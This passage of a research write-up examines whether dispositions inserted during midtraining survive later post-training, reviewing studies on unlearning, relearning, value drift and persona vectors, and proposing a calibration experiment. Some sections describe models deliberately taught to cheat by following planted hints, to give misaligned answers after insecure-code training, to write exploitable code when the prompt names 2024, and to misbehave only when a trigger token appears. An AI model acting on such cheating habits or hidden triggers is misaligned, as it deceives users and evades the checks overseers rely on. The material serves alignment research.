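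In this experiment, the copies that had learned the facts only partly forgot them, and still slightly favoured the correct answers before relearning. Their advantage in relearning remained after a statistical adjustment for this initial difference. Zhou could almost eliminate the difference by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate, but that broke the model, so any savings measured there would have been meaningless.

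Plantinga and colleagues studied a more complete loss by training speech recognition models on one language and then switching them abruptly to another. Accuracy on the first language fell to about the level the models reached with shuffled audio, but the models relearned it 14% faster than models that had never heard it. They also beat models first trained on a related language. The advantage depended on the earliest layers of the network, which process basic features of sound. Faster relearning therefore shows that something useful survived, but it may not be what the researcher was looking for. In the harbour study, what survived might be a tendency to attend to compass directions.

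Savings this small are hard to measure. If the number of examples needed varies by 15% between training runs, detecting a saving of 18% with 80% power takes about ten runs per arm. The developer should also test often at the start, since the advantage in Zhou's experiment had almost vanished by the sixteenth update.

Recovery is simpler to tell from new learning when the model has forgotten facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes reteaching a model two of five forgotten topics and testing it on the other three. After 1,000 steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions correctly, so it had recovered little beyond what it was retaught. This test does not work for a preference, because a never-marked model that learns to book north at ten harbours will probably book north at the eleventh as well. In a run with several markers, however, retraining on the dye marker offers a similar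 test.

### Five ways to suppress a behaviour

He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, implanted unwanted behaviours, removed them by several methods, and then trained the models further. In their first experiment, they taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. To remove the habit, they used 1,000 questions with similar hints and the following five methods:

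- SFT on correct answers.
- Gradient ascent, which makes the cheating answers less likely while training on ordinary answers to preserve the model's abilities.
- GRPO with a reward for the correct answer.
- GRPO after a short round of SFT.
- PEARL, their own variant of GRPO, in which the model also has to continue from the openings of cheating answers, so that it practises recovering from them.

The percentages below are exploit rates. Among the questions a model answers correctly without a hint, the exploit rate is the share on which it switches to the planted wrong answer when the hint appears. The harmless training used 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

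| Method | GPT-OSS-20B, after removal | After harmless training | Qwen3-4B, after removal | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1% | Not reported | 0.3% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO after SFT | 8.0% | Not reported | 1.2% | Not reported |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

Before removal, the larger model followed the hint 70.3% of the time and the smaller one 71.9%. But the original models, which had never learned to cheat, followed it 26.1% and 19.8% of the time, respectively. Most of the methods therefore went beyond undoing the implanted habit and taught the models to ignore hints, which the originals had not fully learned to do.

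This makes the later increases hard to interpret. The rise from 6.0% to 11.5% after SFT could be the implanted habit returning, or the model drifting back towards its original 26.1%. It could also be chance, since it amounts to about five more questions out of just over a hundred. The harmless data can affect the score too. In the smaller model, GRPO failed completely, but the harmless training then lowered the exploit rate from 79.1% to 4.9%. Separating these effects would have required giving the original models the same harmless training, and the researchers report no such control.

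The lowest rate in the table, 0.3% after gradient ascent, comes from a damaged model. When a hint was present, it answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly, so it had stopped giving sensible answers of either kind.

The second experiment used a broader behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-OSS-20B give misaligned answers to unrelated open questions. The researchers removed this tendency with 500 general safety examples, then either gave the model harmless training or retrained it on the insecure code. The percentages for this experiment are the share of 800 answers to eight questions that a judge scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

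| Model | After removal | After harmless training | After 500 insecure examples | After 2,000 | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing to remove | 1.5% | Not reported | 2.5% | 16.3% | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| SFT | 3.6% | 0.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 5.0% | Not reported | 9.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 16.9% |
| GRPO after SFT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 10.1% |
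| PEARL after SFT | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the initial SFT, GRPO left a rate of 0.3% and PEARL left 0.1%, and harmless training barely changed either rate. The paper's text gives lower relearning figures for GRPO, ending at 3.2%, which apparently come from the version without the initial SFT.

Harmless training did not bring the behaviour back under any method tested. The relearning curves are more informative because the first row shows how fast a model learns the behaviour for the first time. The SFT model was well ahead of the original after 500 examples but well behind after 2,000. With eight questions and one training run per method, the early lead is only weak evidence that the SFT model had kept some trace of the behaviour.

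The models suppressed with GRPO or PEARL relearned the behaviour far more slowly than the original model learned it. A model with the behaviour completely erased would relearn it as fast as a never-marked model learns it, so the removal must have added some resistance, which could hide whatever was left of the old behaviour. A developer who removes the northern preference by rewarding southern bookings could get the same result. Training on balanced examples is less likely to add resistance, and giving the same examples to the control arm shows how much they add.

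The choice of method also matters when a model carries several markers. He and colleagues implanted a second behaviour, writing exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Using SFT to remove only the cheating left the second behaviour at 86%, but using GRPO reduced it from 100% to 41.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. The effect was much weaker when they trained only adapters. SFT is therefore the safer way to remove one marker and keep the others for comparison.

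### A behaviour tied to a cue

A behaviour can also be rare in ordinary tests because it now depends on something the tests leave out. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary, then midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave unsafely only in a special mode named by that token. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with instructions stating that it was in this mode. They hoped the harmful tendency would stay tied to the mode, while harmless features of the same data, such as writing in German, would spread beyond it.

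The method partly worked. Without the token in its instructions, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been given the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the averages were 17% and 41%. When the researchers put the token back, misalignment rose to about the level of a model that had received the same fine-tuning but no documents, and they conclude that the behaviour had not been removed.

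Ordinary words related to the token's name, which contains the word "quarantine", also brought some of the behaviour back:

| Mode named in the instructions | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the model scored 0% to 2% with all four prompts, so the words alone did not cause the increase. Models trained on documents about an assistant that talks about baking in the special mode also became about as misaligned when the token was present, so the documents did not have to mention unsafe behaviour to produce the link. The fine-tuning probably created it, since every conversation carried the token. How well the method works depends on the model. It was ineffective at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion.

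A marker could acquire such a cue by accident, because the harbour documents are letters and reports, while SFT trains the model to answer in chat. The developer should repeat the harbour questions in chat, as plain documents and with the fictional assistant's name, and give every version to the control as well. If the preference returns in letters, whether the model expresses it depends on the format. If it returns only with the name, the model may be recalling facts about the fictional assistant rather than expressing a preference of its own.

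### A fresh model trained on the old model's outputs

A model may match the control on every prompt and still hold the marker. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same outputs.

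Next, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other two learned it more slowly, at about the same speed as each other. An experiment in which the models had to relearn multiplication and division gave the same pattern. Only relearning revealed what the formerly bilingual model had retained, since its earlier outputs had given no sign of it.

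Lee and colleagues also applied three ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled each unlearned model by training a new model with random weights to imitate its outputs. The new models relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the models they imitated, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never had it. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had been poor. In arithmetic, the weakest method still left 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten problems, compared with 1.3% for the best.

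When a marker has faded, a useful comparison would be a distilled copy of the model, trained to imitate its outputs. The copy makes nearly the same choices as the faded model, so the two start relearning from nearly the same behavior, but it should lack anything that the outputs did not reveal. If the faded model relearns the northern preference faster than the copy, that suggests it still held some trace of the preference that its outputs did not show. The disadvantage is that this method requires training a model from scratch.

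A variant that takes less computation damages the unlearned model instead of starting from scratch. It shrinks the weights, adds random noise, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More damage makes relearning slower but takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the data, using 60–80% of the computation. For a marker study, replacing all the weights is cleaner, because a partly damaged copy may keep some of the marker. Since the copy shares a starting point with the undamaged model, the preference could also pass through the outputs by subliminal learning.

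### What a score of zero can mean

Suppose the north arm no longer differs from the control on the standard harbour questions. What the developer can conclude depends on the other tests:

| Further result | What it permits the developer to conclude |
|---|---|
| The north arm also fails easy questions or ordinary benchmarks | Nothing about the marker, because the model is damaged |
| The preference returns with a cue, but not in the control | The model still stores the marker, and its expression depends on the cue |
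| The preference returns after harmless training, but not in the control | Earlier training suppressed the marker without erasing it |
| It relearns the preference faster than the control | Something from the insertion remains, though perhaps not the preference itself |
| It relearns at the same speed as the control | The test found no trace large enough to detect |
| It relearns more slowly than the control | The removal created resistance, and the marker may or may not remain |

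The developer should first check whether removing the marker damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Two versions that otherwise worked normally regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed.

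Relearning at the same speed as the control is the best evidence of erasure, but how strong it is depends on how precise the test is. If the 95% confidence interval for savings runs from −10% to 10%, the developer can rule out the 18% saving that Zhou measured, but not a saving of 5%. The result also applies only to the kind of training data used. A model that shows no savings when it trains on short bookings might still show some when it trains on the original letters and reports, so the developer should try both.

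## Whether a marker stands in for the values that matter

Even if every test shows that the northern preference is gone, the developer still doesn't know whether honesty, inserted in the same way, would have gone too. Later training should neither reward nor penalise a good marker, but the preference data that Arora and colleagues labelled reward and penalise honesty thousands of times. Honesty is also probably tied to much of a model's other behaviour. The properties that make a marker easy to measure may therefore make it unrepresentative of values like honesty. Honesty might outlast the marker if later training supports it, or fade sooner if later training opposes it.

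### A rate of background loss

One reply is that a marker need only measure background loss, meaning the loss a disposition suffers when later training ignores it. The developer can then compare other values with that rate. Let *H*₀ be the amount by which early training raises the log-odds of an honest answer, and *H* the total rise in the finished model. If *b* is the share that survives background loss and *p* is the net push from later examples about honesty, then

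*H* = *bH*₀ + *p*

Suppose *H*₀ is 2.0, *H* is 2.5, and a marker in the same run has a retention of 0.6 in log-odds. Applying that retention to honesty attributes 1.2 of the 2.5 to early training and the other 1.3 to later training. Without the marker, it would look as if the early honesty had survived intact and later training had added a little. This split would answer the question that the developer could not settle by looking at the finished model.

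The calculation assumes that the push *p* doesn't depend on what the model learned earlier, but for the trading charter it did. The same ambiguous examples raised the log-odds of following the charter by 2.9 in the model that had earlier been trained on text about it and by 1.1 in the control. The calculation also assumes that *b* is the same for honesty as for the marker.

Real values, like markers, suffer background loss. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on harmless data that contains no refusals can undo a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It is harder to establish whether real values are lost at the same rate as a marker, because most studies of real values were not designed to measure retention.

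### Opinions that nobody planted

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama and Qwen models through post-training. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the opinions quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 percentage points. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca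 were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then used two standard datasets to apply three preference methods: DPO, a variant of it called SimPO, and PPO, a form of RL that uses a learned reward model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which understates the change on some topics. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 1 point with DPO, but by 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

The researchers attribute the general stability to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar position and differ mainly in style. To test this, they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive one as better. On immigration, DPO now raised support by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO still left it unchanged. PPO penalises movement away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

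Whether later training affects a value therefore depends on the data as much as on the value. Standard preference data affects an opinion about immigration much as it affects a harbour preference, so the marker could be a fair guide to what happens to that opinion. The marker would be a poor guide if training used the opposing pairs.

For the same reason, no single training stage sets a model's values in every pipeline. In the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of Olmo 3, the ranking of 265 values changes most during instruction SFT and DPO and least during RL. This ranking is inferred from 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. SFT makes the model more cautious, and DPO then makes it less cautious.

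By contrast, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the production models on most safety tests. A marker inserted before RL could help show whether the later stages left those safety properties unchanged or eroded and then rebuilt them.

Counting later examples that express a value may also underestimate how much the later training data supports it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing SFT examples with an undesirable property often works surprisingly poorly. The remaining examples may support the property without visibly expressing it, which is less likely for an arbitrary marker.

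In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to running a marker study with real opinions. They used 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. By varying the mix of answers in SFT, they produced eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%. They then trained each version again on new mixes.

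A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought all eleven close to even. DPO on a balanced mix left them near where they had started, and no mix restored balance on some paths that included GRPO. The inserted documents of Banaei and colleagues likewise lost more of their effect in SFT than in DPO or RL. The ranking of the stages by how much they overwrite may therefore hold across kinds of content, even if the rates do not. However, a balanced mix of political answers acts directly on the preference, so Liu and colleagues did not measure background loss.

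They also found that models with similar scores can differ in how firmly they hold a preference. They told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models that ended with a Democratic preference after two stages, 39% of the relevant answers flipped if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% if it had already made the model favour Democrats. A real value could likewise be harder to flip than a marker with an equal lead if the model has held the value for longer.

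Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 series of models. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict, then had a user disagree. In most series, the models already gave way to the user before post-training, but the set of questions on which they gave way most changed later. For Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using its own checkpoint after preference training to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%. A real value could therefore keep its average score while the questions on which the model shows it change, and a comparison between a marker and a value in one pipeline may not hold in another.

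### Values that begin in pretraining

Many real dispositions draw on things the model learned long before midtraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For each trait, they prompted the model to portray a character with it and one without it, then took the difference between the average activations. Adding this difference, called a persona vector, to the activations makes the model express the trait more strongly.

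Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour emerged much more weakly than the others. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant, but the directions changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 would mean the same direction. The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that vectors for evil taken during most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

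These models kept the ability to represent a character, which is different from a disposition to act like one. A model can keep a representation of evil throughout training and still behave well. But a value such as honesty can draw on representations that ordinary text keeps in use, while a marker such as a preference between invented harbours has far fewer of these to draw on. If that makes honesty more durable, the marker would overstate honesty's background loss.

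Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether values last better when training includes them from the start. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For one model, about 10% of the pretraining documents contained a short first-person reflection based on a written constitution, often citing its articles. Another model received the same reflections only at the end of pretraining, and a third received none. All three then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, whose answers also cited the constitution.

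To test whether a value could survive without support in post-training, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article, doing this separately for each of five articles. On prompts that called for the missing article, the model with reflections from the start still cited it, on average, 21% as often as it did after the full SFT. The model without reflections never cited it. The 21% compares two versions of SFT rather than readings before and after SFT, so it is not retention as defined here. The remaining examples still taught the model to cite the other articles, which probably helped it recall the missing one, and a marker with no related values in the SFT data would not have that help.

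The early reflections also affected choices. On moral dilemmas unlike the training data, the model that had them from the start chose the risky option 19 points less often than the model that received them late. In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was about 4 points. A marker inserted in midtraining may therefore be weak evidence about a value present from the start, especially in larger models.

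Other results from the same models suggest that background loss varies between real dispositions:

- Changing the chat format at test time destroyed much of the models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) but barely changed their answers to questions about values.
- Adding safety examples to SFT greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks but had little effect on the constitution questions or the dilemmas.
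- After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with no clear protection from early reflections. Scores on values fell too, but the models with early reflections kept their lead.

The chemistry results don't provide two comparable rates of loss. Almost all the harmful requests had failed in every model before the training, so no model had a lead to retain. The training also damaged the models' ability to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they scored values. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented both kinds of loss. Minder and colleagues have not tested whether the values survive RL.

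### Values that the reward supports

RL can reinforce a value in ways it would never reinforce an arbitrary marker. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of OpenAI's usual RL data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model outscored one trained with the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

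The improvement depended more on the reward than on the conversations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they selected improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health improved 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them unrelated to health. A reward given in medical conversations can therefore strengthen honesty in coding, but ordinary RL contains no comparable reward for a marker value about northern harbours.

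The trained traits also resisted attempts to override them. A prompt telling the model to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on health tests by 0.25, but the new model's by only 0.12. Prompts asking for careful guidance helped both about equally, so the new model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned the new model and a model that had received no RL on bad medical advice. Scores on four tests fell by these amounts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

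| Test | Model without RL | Model with beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that this comparison lacks a model with ordinary RL, so RL of any kind might have made the existing behaviour harder to change. A marker could help separate the explanations. The developer would reward the northern preference in 5% of the RL data for one pair of models, give another pair ordinary RL, and fine-tune both pairs on southern bookings. If the preference started at the same rate in both pairs but fell less where it had been rewarded, reward could make even an arbitrary disposition durable. If it didn't, the durability of the beneficial traits might depend on their links with one another.

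### A calibration experiment

Existing evidence can't show whether a marker's background loss predicts that of a real value, but a developer can test this directly by inserting both in the same run. The markers should range from arbitrary to value-like, so that any effect of content appears as a trend. Each disposition needs two opposite versions, both respectable:

| Disposition | First version | Opposite version |
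|---|---|---|
| Harbour choice | Book the northern harbour | Book the southern harbour |
| Order of service in a dye workshop | Serve whoever has waited longest | Serve whoever has the most urgent need |
| Records in a seed archive | Publish them | Keep growers' affairs private |
| Candour in everyday advice | Mention a minor flaw the user hasn't asked about | Answer only the question asked |

Of the four dispositions, candour is the real value. The other three belong to separate invented settings, and only the harbour choice is fully arbitrary. Instead of relying on this order, the developer should grade the dispositions by how much each one shifts when a prompt tells the model to be honest, fair or kind.

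The developer inserts all four dispositions in midtraining, using pilot studies to set doses that give a gap of about 44 points between opposite versions of each. With 24 models, each version of each disposition can occur equally often with each version of the others. The developer then trains one copy of each model with neutral SFT and another with ordinary SFT.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a way to prepare the neutral data. A language model labelled 50,000 examples from a public SFT collection, and the researchers removed any relevant to at least one of 66 values. They then drew 19,748 of the rest, keeping roughly the original mix of sources. For the calibration, the developer would add the four inserted dispositions to the list of values. The filtered data might still support candour in ways the filter missed, as Google DeepMind's experience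 with filtering suggests.

After neutral SFT, the developer uses the three markers to predict candour's retention and records the prediction before looking at the result. Here are three possible outcomes, with invented figures:

| Retention after neutral SFT | One shared rate | A trend | Markers mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour choice | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Order of service | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
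| Archive records | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Candour | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The harbour marker's retention can serve as *b* in the formula if markers and values share one retention rate. If retention instead varies with how value-like the target is, the developer has to adjust *b* for that. In the last column, the markers' retention rates are close to one another but differ from candour's, so a study that used only markers would have given false confidence.

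The experiment can detect only large discrepancies. If training runs vary as much as Baines and colleagues' controls did, each retention figure has a standard error of about 0.07, even ignoring error in the starting lead. The figures for two dispositions would then have to differ by about 0.2 for the developer to be confident that the difference is real.

Ordinary SFT tests the formula's other assumption, that later examples push every model equally. If they do, the log-odds difference between the candid and the reticent models should shrink by about the same share as in the neutral branch. If it shrinks much more or much less, the effect of later training depends on the values the model already has, and the developer cannot simply add the two contributions.

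A marker that fails to predict the rate could still be useful for choosing between training recipes. To test this, the developer would add branches with DPO, RL and different SFT data, and rank them by how much of each disposition they preserve. If the ranking is the same for the harbour preference and candour, the marker can help identify the recipe that overwrites least.

The method would fail as a guide to real values if the markers gave a badly wrong estimate of how much candour was retained, a wrong estimate for a second real value such as concern for animals, and a wrong ranking of the recipes. It would then measure only what happens to arbitrary preferences. A success would apply only to the pipeline tested, so the developer would need to recalibrate after a major change to the post-training data or methods.
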